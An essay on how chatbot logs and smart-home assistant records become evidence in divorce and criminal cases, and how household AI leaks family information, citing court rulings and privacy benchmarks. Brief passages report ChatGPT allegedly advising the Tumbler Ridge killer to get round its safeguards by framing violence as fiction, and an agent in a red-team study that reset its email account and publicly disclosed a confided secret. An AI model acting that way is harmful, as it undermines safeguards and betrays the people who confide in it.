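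Weinberger Law Group's *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You* says that a spouse who wants the other's chat history must go through the legal process and may get only limited, relevant material. The wife should not try to get around this by guessing her husband's password. With a shared speaker, the person who registered it has an advantage. If the husband holds the account, he may be able to look through his wife's requests without asking any court, while she would have to ask for his.

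If he refuses or has deleted the chats, she could try to subpoena OpenAI, but this is harder. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts when communication and storage companies may disclose the contents of users' messages. It has exceptions for law enforcement but none for ordinary civil lawsuits, and courts have used it to block civil subpoenas for emails and private social media messages. Colorado Lawyer predicts that courts will treat chatbots the same way, unless the user consents.

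One difficulty is that a person typing to a chatbot is not writing to anybody. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, surveillance law specialists quoted in Stanford CIS (2026), argue that a prompt still counts as protected content "even if there is no second party or communicant". This seems sensible, since people can reveal as much to a chatbot as in an email.

But on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia were suing the company over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI wanted the killer's chats to stay sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley ordered the chats released with narrow redactions. The wife's lawyer would certainly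 cite her finding, even though Corley did not rule that the Act never covers chatbots and OpenAI was a defendant rather than a third party holding the records.

### Are chats with an AI protected?

The husband's lawyer would probably argue that some of the chats are confidential. In February 2026, two American judges responded very differently to this argument.

Bradley Heppner was a financial executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports about his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about thirty-one documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege and *work product* protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

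Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claims of privilege and work product. Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered enough to defeat the privilege claim. He also thought Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, given what Anthropic's policy said about disclosure. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, because he said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But he had done so on his own initiative, and sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither asked for the documents nor put their own strategy into them.

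Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. A Vermont judge had treated a lawyer's clerk similarly in 1850. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality is less convincing. Applied strictly, it would also threaten the privilege of emails, because email companies store messages and may have to disclose them to the authorities.

On 10 February, the day Rakoff first announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she was suing wanted all documents about her use of AI in the case. Patti held that her material was work product, and that she would have lost the protection only by disclosing it to an opponent or in a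 way likely to reach one. He found that using ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons".

Patti also refused because the companies had filed their motion after the deadline and because he thought the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the burden of producing it. His remark about tools is therefore a weaker precedent than it sounds. The same order required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, so her chats about the lawsuit received more protection than her medical records.

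The judges also applied different rules. The federal civil rule that Patti quoted protects documents prepared "by another party or its representative", which, read literally, includes a party working alone. Rakoff was hearing a criminal case and followed appeal decisions that treat the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking.

Several family lawyers have told clients that *Heppner* applies to them. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* says the case's principles apply broadly, and JD Supra's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* warns people in North Carolina that any AI chat about a legal issue outside the attorney-client relationship is "a potential exhibit". This advice is probably right about attorney-client privilege but too broad about work product, since several civil courts have ruled the other way.

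Rakoff did not decide what is relevant in a custody dispute or whether a company must answer a wife's subpoena. He also did not consider a smart speaker that records someone other than the account holder. Neither ruling would help a husband who had asked a chatbot how to hide an affair, because he was not preparing for litigation.

### From narrowing to trial

In June 2026, in *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, quashed an entire civil subpoena sent directly to OpenAI. John Recchio, who was representing himself in a business dispute, had used ChatGPT for his court papers. His opponents wanted the prompts, uploads and outputs behind those papers, plus everything that mentioned them, their company or the case. Fischer followed *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado federal decision that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use these tools,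 even though they know a company stores what they type.

Recchio's opponents intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). They have a reasonable argument, because New York protects only material prepared solely for litigation, and Recchio may have mentioned them to ChatGPT for other reasons.

Texas judge Grant Dorfman had taken more care the day before. He privately read the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a company executive, protected those prepared for the lawsuit and ordered the company to hand over certain pages that were not prepared for it. The company also had to list which documents exchanged in the case had been put into ChatGPT, as Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* explains. A family judge could use the same method for a chat history that mixes legal questions with confessions, recipes and the children's homework.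 It takes time, but it avoids giving one spouse the other's entire history.

The judge can also issue a *protective order*, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The order in *Morgan* barred the parties from putting confidential information into an AI service unless the provider had agreed by contract not to train on the information or share it, and to delete it on request. In a divorce, a similar term could stop the wife from pasting her husband's chats into her own chatbot.

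A protective order does not guarantee secrecy once the chats become part of the court record. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Corley wanted specific, compelling reasons for sealing them and called OpenAI's blanket request "particularly inappropriate", partly because the press had already published much of the material. Family courts have their own sealing rules, which vary by state.

At trial, the husband's own messages would usually be admissible against him. But his wife would first have to show that he wrote them, which could be difficult if the family shared a tablet. The judge might also exclude material that she had properly obtained. Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reports that even in Heppner's case, Rakoff suggested the documents could be problematic if prosecutors used them at trial.

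A Washington Post review, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), found chatbot logs cited in only 12 court cases over two years. The number of requests for logs is probably much higher, because most evidence lawyers collect never reaches a courtroom.

### Police warrants and European courts

If the husband's threats were criminal, the police could investigate too. A spouse's civil request needs only to be relevant and proportionate, but a search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that the Stored Communications Act probably requires a warrant for stored chats, though they thought its outdated definitions might lead a court to decide otherwise.

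Police often don't need the company's help. The FBI took Heppner's documents from his home, and a defence lawyer told the Post that most people consent when officers ask to look through their phones. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests. That was over four times as many as in the same period a year earlier, but a tiny share of its users.

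In 2016, Arkansas police investigating a death at James Bates's house obtained a warrant for recordings from his Amazon Echo, an early attempt to use a household speaker as evidence. Amazon resisted, arguing that the First Amendment protected requests to the device and its replies. The dispute drew wide attention, but Bates then consented to the release and prosecutors later dropped the case, so the court never ruled on Amazon's argument.

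European divorce courts usually have less use for a spouse's chats. Since April 2022, couples in England and Wales have been able to divorce without alleging fault, so evidence of an affair seldom matters. The courts still need honest financial disclosure, and evidence of violence can affect the arrangements for children. English judges also discourage spouses from taking each other's files without permission. In *Tchenguiz v Imerman* (2010), a wife's brothers copied a huge number of files from her husband's computer account, and the Court of Appeal made her side give them back. Most continental countries have no general equivalent of American discovery, and a party typically has to identify the particular document she wants.

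European data protection law lets people ask a company for their own data and, in many cases, demand its deletion. A wife could use the right of access to obtain her own requests to a smart speaker, but it does not entitle her to her husband's. The right to deletion does not cover data needed for legal claims.

### Orders to preserve deleted chats

Courts sometimes have to preserve evidence before they know whether anyone may use it. Roman law did this by barring a newly divorced woman from freeing her slaves for sixty days, and a modern judge can issue a *preservation order* forbidding the deletion of records.

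The best-known order of this kind for a chatbot came in a copyright case that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be infringing copyright.

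The court order requiring OpenAI to keep deleted chats also covered those of anyone who had asked how to leave a violent husband and did not want him to find out. According to Terms.Law's *OpenAI Court Case* (2025), OpenAI had to suspend European users' right to erasure for a time. The duty to keep new chats ended in autumn 2025, but OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved for the case.

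The plaintiffs then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations with the users' identities removed. OpenAI offered only the ones that matched search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, because even chats that seemed irrelevant might bear on its fair use defence (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He thought the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the authorities had secretly wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*).

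Stein's reasoning does not fit a speaker that starts recording by mistake, because nobody in the room has volunteered anything. Removing names also protects families less than it seems to, because a chat about the only doctor in a small village and her husband's drinking would still identify both of them to any neighbour.

In a divorce, a preservation order would normally cover only the couple's own accounts. Caesar Hawkins, the surgeon in the Duchess of Kingston's trial, could destroy his notes because he had no duty to keep them. An American spouse who deletes relevant chats after the case begins risks a penalty, and the judge may assume the chats were damaging.

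### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" because people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes his proposal and the counterargument that existing privileges protect defined professional relationships, in which the professional owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. Rakoff cited the law professor Ira Robbins, who argued similarly in JOLT Digest that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship".

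Robbins also stresses how much evidence American courts want before they create a privilege. When the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, nearly every state already had one, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Nobody has comparable evidence for chatbots, and huge numbers of people have confided in them without any privilege.

The best argument for the privilege is fairness. A husband with money can tell a lawyer embarrassing facts about his marriage in confidence, while his wife may have only a chatbot, and her questions to it could become exhibits in his case. *Warner* would give some protection to questions she asked while preparing for the lawsuit, but none to those she asked in the months when she was deciding whether to leave.

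A broad privilege could also let a violent husband hide a chat in which he planned to frighten his wife, or let a company hide its product's answers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI wanted the logs sealed, while the plaintiffs were arguing that ChatGPT's replies were part of the harm. Giving the privilege to the user and not to the company is a fairly simple way to stop companies from using it. Stopping the husband would need exceptions for threats and crimes, which other privileges already have.

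Arizona's House of Representatives passed a bill on privileged communications with AI by 53 votes to 4 in February 2026, but it stalled in March, according to PolicyRisk's *Arizona HB 2410* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that privilege exists for people who may have done wrong, perhaps without knowing it, and that the bill would let courts develop the details (News From The States).

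A privilege limited to legal or medical help would be much easier to defend than one covering everything an AI system collects at home, because the system also collects material, such as doorbell camera footage, when nobody is seeking help from it.

### When somebody else hears the spouses talk

Spouses already have a privilege for some of what they say to each other. In England, an 1853 Act kept spouses from testifying in adultery cases and also protected each of them from being forced to disclose what the other had told them during the marriage. But a maid who had overheard the conversation could still repeat it in court.

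American courts usually treat a conversation in front of a third person as not confidential, so a couple who quarrelled in front of a servant at dinner could not claim privilege for what they said. In *Wolfle v. United States* (1934), a man had dictated a letter for his wife to a stenographer, and the Supreme Court let the stenographer testify about it, reasoning that spouses can normally write to each other without such help. Older decisions often let a hidden eavesdropper testify, but many modern rules protect a couple who had no reason to think anybody was listening.

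The chatbot rulings conflict on whether a device counts as a third person. Rakoff held that Heppner had given up any privilege in what he typed, just as if he had told another person. Patti thought a program was only a tool, even if it had "administrators somewhere in the background". A couple who ask a chatbot to settle an argument have chosen to share it with the chatbot's maker, so they could lose their privilege under Rakoff's approach. It would be unfair to apply that approach to a speaker that detected its wake word by mistake, because the spouses were talking only to each other. A camera that both spouses know is always recording falls between these two cases.

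In most American divorces this makes little difference, because the privilege generally does not apply when spouses sue each other. The wife can testify to what her husband said, and a recording would help confirm or contradict her account. The privilege matters more when a prosecutor or an outsider wants to use the conversation as evidence.

US federal law generally forbids recording a private conversation unless at least one participant consents, and some states require everyone's consent. A husband who deliberately leaves a device recording to eavesdrop on his wife and her sister may be committing a crime, and the court may refuse to admit the recording as evidence.

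### How reliable are the records?

A good recording is better evidence of what people said than a servant's memory, because it preserves the exact words and tone of voice, and a judge can replay it. But a recording that starts late can mislead. A smart speaker might capture a wife shouting but miss what her husband said a minute earlier. Anyone can now also fake a voice convincingly, so a court should prefer the company's original file to a clip from one spouse's phone.

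Transcripts are less dependable because speech-recognition software makes mistakes, especially when people talk over each other or a television is on, and it sometimes adds words nobody said. Dropping "didn't" from "I didn't hit her" can turn a denial into a confession. If the recording still exists, the court should listen to it.

A chat log usually preserves exactly what somebody typed, including spelling mistakes. One message that later turned up in court read, according to the Post, "My dad Said that I'm will get a settlement worth of 1million dollar." The log is excellent evidence that the user typed this, weaker evidence that the user's father said it, and almost no evidence that the money was coming.

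People also lie to chatbots and write fiction with them. The Canadian Press cites a report that ChatGPT had told the Tumbler Ridge killer how to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional. A husband who writes crime stories might have many chats about men murdering their wives. A court would need other evidence to tell whether such chats were really fiction, as the Maryland judges did with the testimony of partisan servants in *Hawkins*.

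Summaries deserve the least trust, because an AI may leave out a joke, confuse two speakers or invent a detail that makes the account more coherent. If someone asks an assistant months later what the husband said in March, it may produce a plausible answer without having any record of the conversation. Church court judges didn't get servants' exact words either, because clerks rewrote the answers in the third person, but the clerks had the witness in front of them.

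An AI system cannot meaningfully take an oath, and a threat of prison for perjury would not make its answers more accurate. Lawyers can cross-examine an engineer about how the system works, and in 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony. Questioning the AI itself is a poor substitute because its answer may depend on how the lawyer words the question, and the company may have replaced the version that made the record.

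Something like this happened in *Heppner*. Prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it was not a lawyer and couldn't provide formal advice. Rakoff quoted the reply to support his view that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude. But the prosecutors had asked the question for their own case, and the answer didn't show what Claude had told Heppner months earlier.

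## What do AI systems reveal about a family when no court asks?

Lawyers will never ask for most families' AI records. A husband is much more likely to scroll through his wife's questions on the shared tablet, or to ask the kitchen speaker what she is doing on Thursday. These are casual disclosures, like a servant's gossip, and no judge decides beforehand what is relevant.

### When is it proper to pass something on?

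A family assistant has to pass on some information to be useful, so *contextual integrity*, proposed by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, is a better test of how well it works than secrecy. Contextual integrity treats a flow of information as proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody shared the information. According to *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025), those norms depend on the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which people in that setting pass it on.

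Suppose Anna asks the family's assistant to remind her about an appointment at a fertility clinic. Her visiting mother-in-law asks it whether Anna is free on Thursday morning, and it replies that Anna will be at the clinic at ten. Anna is the subject, the assistant is the sender and her mother-in-law is the recipient. The information is about Anna's health, and she shared it on the understanding that the assistant would use it to remind her. The reply breaks those terms. The assistant could have kept to them by answering, "She's busy until noon." Telling Anna's doctor about the clinic might have been fine.

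The theory also allows breaking a norm for a good cause. If Anna collapsed and a paramedic asked what drugs she was taking, her health would matter more than the terms of the reminder.

Contextual integrity works best where people already agree on the norms, as they mostly do about doctors and patients. Families' norms vary much more. Some couples know each other's passwords while others would be insulted to be asked for them, and few households have discussed what one member may ask a smart speaker about another. Some information also belongs to more than one person. If Anna tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her husband, the chat is about him too. Seymour (2020), in *Re-Thinking Smartness*, points out that European data protection law is poorly suited to data that people create together at home, because it covers only the rights of individuals.

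### Can language models keep a secret?

In ConfAIde, a 2023 test of the AI language models behind chatbots, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) extended such tests to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails.

Both tests gave the model only a little information to manage. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that remember a great deal. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts arising from events such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. The model received all of one person's facts and was asked to write messages on that person's behalf, for instance to a landlord about a lease. Each message required some of the facts, but others were inappropriate to include.

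In some of the more startling leaks, a message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant had lost her nursing licence, one to a company's benefits office included a divorce case number, and one to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. The models usually picked the right general subject but failed to separate the details that mattered from those that didn't. A message to a university's financial aid office, for example, might include the necessary financial facts along with several unnecessary ones.

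The leak rates ranged from about 15 per cent for GPT-4o to 69 per cent for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet at 44. The researchers ran each task five times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it did not belong, so a model with a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fact on each attempt would be counted as leaking it about 23 per cent of the time. With only one attempt per task, GPT-5 leaked 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after forty. The cumulative figure is probably more useful for a family, since a household assistant might write forty messages in a month and nobody can take back a disclosure.

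GPT-4o leaked the least, partly because it included only 44 per cent of the facts its messages needed, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-5. Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first made it leave out necessary facts as well as private ones. Larger models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before writing was the most promising change, and it reduced leaks in one Qwen model with almost no loss of usefulness. Leaks also increased as the researchers added more irrelevant private facts to the memory, and a real assistant's memory accumulates such facts over the years.

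Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge which facts each recipient should see. It answered as three types of people, from very private to unconcerned, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. Scoring only these facts makes the leaks they found hard to excuse, but it also excludes the disagreements that make family life difficult, probably including whether a mother-in-law should hear about a fertility clinic.

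### Several people, one assistant

Tests of shared assistants come closer to conditions in a home. *GateMem* (2026) simulated 23 households, each with about ten people, including spouses, children, nannies, cleaners and guests, who all talked to the same assistant. Over more than 200 turns per episode, they changed plans, gave permissions and asked the assistant to forget things. The questions put to it at intervals included legitimate ones, ones from people with no right to the answer, and attempts to recover information after a request to delete it. Most of the improper requests came from people with a plausible connection to the household and were not obvious attacks. A nanny, for example, needs the children's timetable but not details of their parents' finances.

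The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest gave the model the whole history each time. Another searched the history for relevant passages and attached labels showing who could see what. The table gives some of the household results.

| Model and type of memory | Legitimate requests answered properly | Failures to withhold information from the wrong person | Failures to forget after a deletion request |
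|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4, search with access labels | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole history | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search with access labels | 41.3% | 19.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, whole history | 65.8% | 29.3% | 36.4% |

Access labels worked much better in the simulated offices than in the households. In the offices, GPT-5.4 failed to withhold information 20 per cent of the time with labels, down from 34 per cent without them, though the share of legitimate requests it answered properly also fell, from 90 to 76 per cent. In the households, the labels roughly halved usefulness and barely reduced the leaks. This may be because offices have job titles and projects, which are fairly easy to turn into rules, while permission at home is often unspoken and changes from week to week.

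A model can also fail to forget by confirming deleted information that someone else supplies. In one of *GateMem*'s medical scenarios, a pharmacist asked whether a deleted instruction had been to ask for the house manager, Rosa, after six o'clock. A simple "yes" would have restored the whole instruction. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the information is gone, since an assistant that claims to remember nothing passes even if the company still has a copy.

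*GateMem* made the task easier by telling the assistant who was asking. A smart speaker in a kitchen has to work this out from the voice. In *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one person told a voice model a secret, and then either the same person or someone else asked about it. In the easiest version, the first person told the model not to share the secret with anyone. In the next, the first person asked to keep it "between us", so the model was supposed to tell only them. The hardest version gave no instruction, and the model had to recognise that, for example, a worry about medical results is private.

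In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 81 per cent of the easiest cases correctly, 76 per cent of the middle ones and 66 per cent of the hardest. In the hardest version, when a different person asked for the secret, Gemini failed to withhold it about three times in ten. Most of the freely available models did no better than chance on the two harder versions, scoring around 50 per cent.

Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle is a lack of common sense about what is private, but their comparison suggests that recognising the speaker matters at least as much. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 55 per cent of the hardest English cases right from audio, but 85 per cent when given the same conversations as text with the speakers labelled. Sisters often sound alike, as do fathers and sons, so a family may be harder to protect than a group of strangers. Accuracy in English fell by about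 five or six points when the researchers used a similar-sounding voice.

The researchers gave an open model called Kimi-Audio extra training on thousands of hours of speech, including many conversations about secrets, and its score on the hardest English cases rose from 50 to 78 per cent. It kept nearly all its general speech abilities, but a version trained only on the privacy examples lost some of them.

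This test used invented secrets and mostly synthetic voices, although the same pattern appeared when 18 volunteers recorded some of the dialogues. *GateMem*'s households were also invented. Companies have since released stronger models, which may leak less.

Research on real families is scarce. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found 118 distinct risks to people who share an assistant or come into contact with somebody else's. Only six concerned households, while 31 concerned workplaces. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of the 118 risks and had only suggested one for most of the others.

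### How family information gets out

The simplest leak happens without any mistake by the AI, because anyone who shares an account can usually read its history. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Chen et al., 2026), an interview study, reports that people with shared chatbot accounts left out sensitive details, deleted chats or moved to private accounts because they expected others to look. Some did look, to check whether the others were following the account's rules. People had also asked the chatbot about disagreements with someone who shared the account, and that person later confronted them with what they had typed.

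Such a confrontation can do more damage than the original complaint. A woman who writes "my husband never listens" to a chatbot may be calming herself down before talking to him. If he finds the chat, he reads the harshest version of her complaint and learns that she told a chatbot before she told him.

Sharing AI accounts to save money exposes more about a family. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study of young people, parents and teachers in Saudi Arabia, participants described buying shares in ChatGPT subscriptions from strangers through online advertisements. Medical records, personal photographs and private family messages then appeared in chat histories that strangers could open. Many parents also shared an account with their children, partly to monitor them.

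Monitoring an eight-year-old is ordinary parenting, but it is harder to defend monitoring a sixteen-year-old, who may want to ask about sex, religion or a parent's drinking. Seymour notes that parents and teenagers disagree sharply about whether parents should monitor teenagers' devices. Chen and colleagues describe families in which parents inspected histories, required permission or screened questions before the child could send them. They also report proposals for separate profiles and adjustable supervision, which would let a parent set limits without reading everything.

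Guests have even less control, because they may not know that anything is listening. A wearable assistant or note-taking app can pick up a visitor's conversation while it helps its owner. Researchers have built systems that filter out other people's voices or process only the owner's speech, which could prevent leaks by keeping guests' speech out of the device's data. The usual alternative is to rely on the owner to warn people, but a host with a device in every room is unlikely to warn every visitor.

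A smart speaker can also reveal private information to guests. If it announces a reminder about Anna's fertility clinic appointment while she is alone in the kitchen, nobody else hears it, but during dinner the whole table does. A silent message to her phone would keep the appointment private, provided that her husband doesn't see her notifications.

An assistant connected to email and calendars can reveal things nobody told it. Chen and colleagues describe agents that combine details from one person's messages and documents to infer sensitive facts about relatives and friends. For example, a brother's cancelled holiday, an invoice from a solicitor and a request to borrow the spare room might together suggest that his marriage is ending. He may never have used the assistant, and so never had a chance to change its settings.

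The newest risk comes from agents that deal with other people or other agents. One family's assistant might arrange childcare with another's and explain that the father can't collect the children because he has lost his licence. Studies in Chen and colleagues' review found that agents do disclose private information in conversations with outsiders. Models also leaked more in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one ones, and a leak in a group reaches more people.

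In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. A woman named Natalie asked an agent belonging to a man named Chris to keep a made-up password secret and delete the email containing it. The agent responded by resetting its email account. The next day, Chris asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. It published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealing that there had been a secret. This was a single, deliberately provoked case, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in this way. But a husband who read a similar post about his wife would learn that she had a secret and could ask her about it.

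### Watching a partner

A husband who holds the account for the household's speaker, cameras and locks may be able to track his wife's movements and what she asks the speaker. He can also remove her access if she objects.

In 2018 The New York Times interviewed more than thirty people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers, about the use of smart-home devices in domestic abuse. They described abusers who used phone apps to watch and listen to their partners and to control things in the home remotely. One woman found that the code for her front door changed every day. Typically one partner had installed the devices and knew all the passwords. The interviews show that an abuser often needs only a device's ordinary controls, though not how common such abuse is.

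An AI assistant makes it easier to watch a household. A husband would otherwise have to sit through a week of doorbell footage, but a good assistant could give him a list of who came to the house while he was away. The experiments on leaks mostly don't test for this danger, because they count only disclosure to the wrong person as a failure. Software that lets the account holder see everything can help him spy on his wife without breaking any of its rules.

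Separate accounts would help, as would letting everyone in the home see who has looked at the records. But safety advice has to consider what the abuser will notice. If a woman suddenly disappears from the shared account, he may realize she is planning to leave, so she may be safer using a friend's phone and leaving the speaker as it is.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as users, from everyone else. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards people it does not represent. If it negotiated with a builder for a homeowner, it would argue for the homeowner but should not deceive the builder. The constitution also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, which gives it a reason to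 refuse to help one spouse track the other.

Under the constitution, Claude may raise concerns about wrongdoing with the person it is working for, or decline to continue. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be justified, but wants Claude to basically rule it out for now unless someone with the authority has approved it. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

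This seems right for most homes. A scream that a model hears may come from a film, and a confession it reads may be part of a short story. Eliza Haywood's advice to maids to "say nothing on surmise" applies even better to a system that cannot check the next room. But this approach gives less protection to people in real danger. If a wife tells Claude that her husband has hit her, Claude can explain how to reach a helpline or the police, but she has to make the call.

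In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Faithfulness to human intent is now its foundation, alongside values such as harm minimisation and human agency. Faithfulness is fairly simple when one person uses an account. But when a husband asks a shared assistant what his wife has been asking about, his intent is clear, so any reason to refuse must come from the other values or from recognising that she is a user too.

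A business that builds a product on one of these models can add stricter instructions. *Trilemma* (2026) includes one for an office agent that knows an employee's private feelings. It forbids the agent to state them, hint at them or give them away through "what you conspicuously avoid". Even calling the reason for a decision "personal" would reveal too much. This is close to Haywood's warning about trivial remarks, and it shows how much a thorough rule has to cover. The rule would also be hard to follow in a family, where a suspicious person will often take "I can't tell you that" as confirmation.

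### Alerts to parents and police

Even if a model never reports anyone, the company that runs it might, because it can scan conversations separately and have its staff decide what to do. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, it sent their chats to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

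The word "imminent" matters a great deal. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account months before the shooting and considered telling the police, but decided the chats did not meet its threshold for doing so. A lower threshold might have brought in the police sooner. It would also send officers to the homes of many people who were angry, joking or writing fiction, and some users would stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it might have talked out of violence.

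OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can set limits but cannot normally read the chats. If the company's systems detect signs of self-harm, trained staff review them and may alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. This is much closer to contextual integrity than a shared password, because the parent learns about the danger without seeing everything else the teenager has typed.

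Alerting a parent works less well when the parent is the reason for the distress. A girl whose father beats her might tell a chatbot that she wants to die, and the alert could go to him. He would learn from even a carefully worded message that she has been talking to someone. A reviewer who has read her chats may realise that he is the cause and hold the alert back, but a girl who is frightened of her father may not have mentioned the beatings.

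## How far are household AI systems like servants?

In 2006 Lynne Hamill compared families living in a smart house with people who employed servants in nineteenth-century Britain. Hamill concluded that people did not want household devices to be very human or to have much autonomy. Designers should therefore keep people firmly in control and make devices unseen and unheard as far as possible.

Victorian employers often wanted much the same from their servants. In *Ask Jeeves*, the media historian Krajewski describes how conversation between masters and servants shrank during the nineteenth century to little more than short commands. He quotes the novelist William Thackeray, who boasted in 1850 that "we never speak a word to the servant who waits on us", even after twenty years.

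Amazon did not follow the advice about human qualities. Lingel and Crawford (2020) report in *Alexa, Tell Me about Your Mother* that Amazon's designers gave the voice assistant Alexa a fondness for kayaking and a backstory as the daughter of a Colorado librarian and a physics professor. Many people bought the speakers anyway. Hamill's finding about autonomy has held up better. In 2018 some of the speakers began laughing unprompted, and owners compared them to poltergeists and murderous robots. In *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, Atalaia and Gunderson (2025) study this fear in amateur horror stories and in Amazon's advertising, including a comic film about Alexa reading minds and revealing secrets.

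### Whose butler is it?

*The Rationalization of Leisure* (Weinberg, 2019) quotes at length Nicholas Negroponte, a pioneer of human-machine interaction, who thought a computer interface should resemble "a well-trained English butler". It would recognise callers, interrupt only at suitable moments and perhaps "tell a white lie on your behalf", much as Roberts taught servants to say that their employer was engaged. Negroponte also thought it fine for people who knew the butler to have an advantage over strangers, but this is less acceptable in a home where the person who knows the butler best is a jealous husband.

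Two legal scholars, Stucke and Ezrachi, write that "no one likes a snooping butler", especially one that profits at your expense, and they ask who a household AI assistant really works for. The family pays it no salary, and a large technology company covers the costs, controls the data and decides what the assistant recommends. The company could use what it learns to estimate the most a customer would pay, or to notice when her willpower is low, and then steer her towards its own products. She might put up with this because a new assistant would have to learn her habits from scratch.

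Their argument is mostly about shopping and politics. A company that wants to sell a woman groceries has no obvious reason to tell her husband about her lover. But her husband might open the records it keeps for commercial reasons, or a court might order the company to produce them. Many families now pay for a chatbot subscription, which weakens the point about salaries, though this does not help a wife much if her husband is the subscriber.

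### Objections to the servant image

Some scholars object to the comparison. Phan's *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* (2019) uses advertisements and reviews to argue that Alexa imitates an idealised servant with the voice of an educated white woman. This image leaves out what domestic service was like and misrepresents who holds power, because the user feels like a master while the company collects the data.

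Magazines and advertisers flattered people with the promise of mechanical servants long before Alexa. Weinberg describes a 1957 magazine article that told readers they would have robot "slaves" by 1965, and advertisements that sold kitchen appliances as electric servants. Housewives were supposed to feel in command of the machines, but expectations of cleanliness rose and the women ended up with more work.

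Comparing household AI to a servant can also hide the people who do the work. In 2019, leaks and investigations revealed that Google, Amazon and Apple had contractors listen to and transcribe users' recordings without telling the users. Some families who thought they were talking to a machine were therefore heard by people they had never met.

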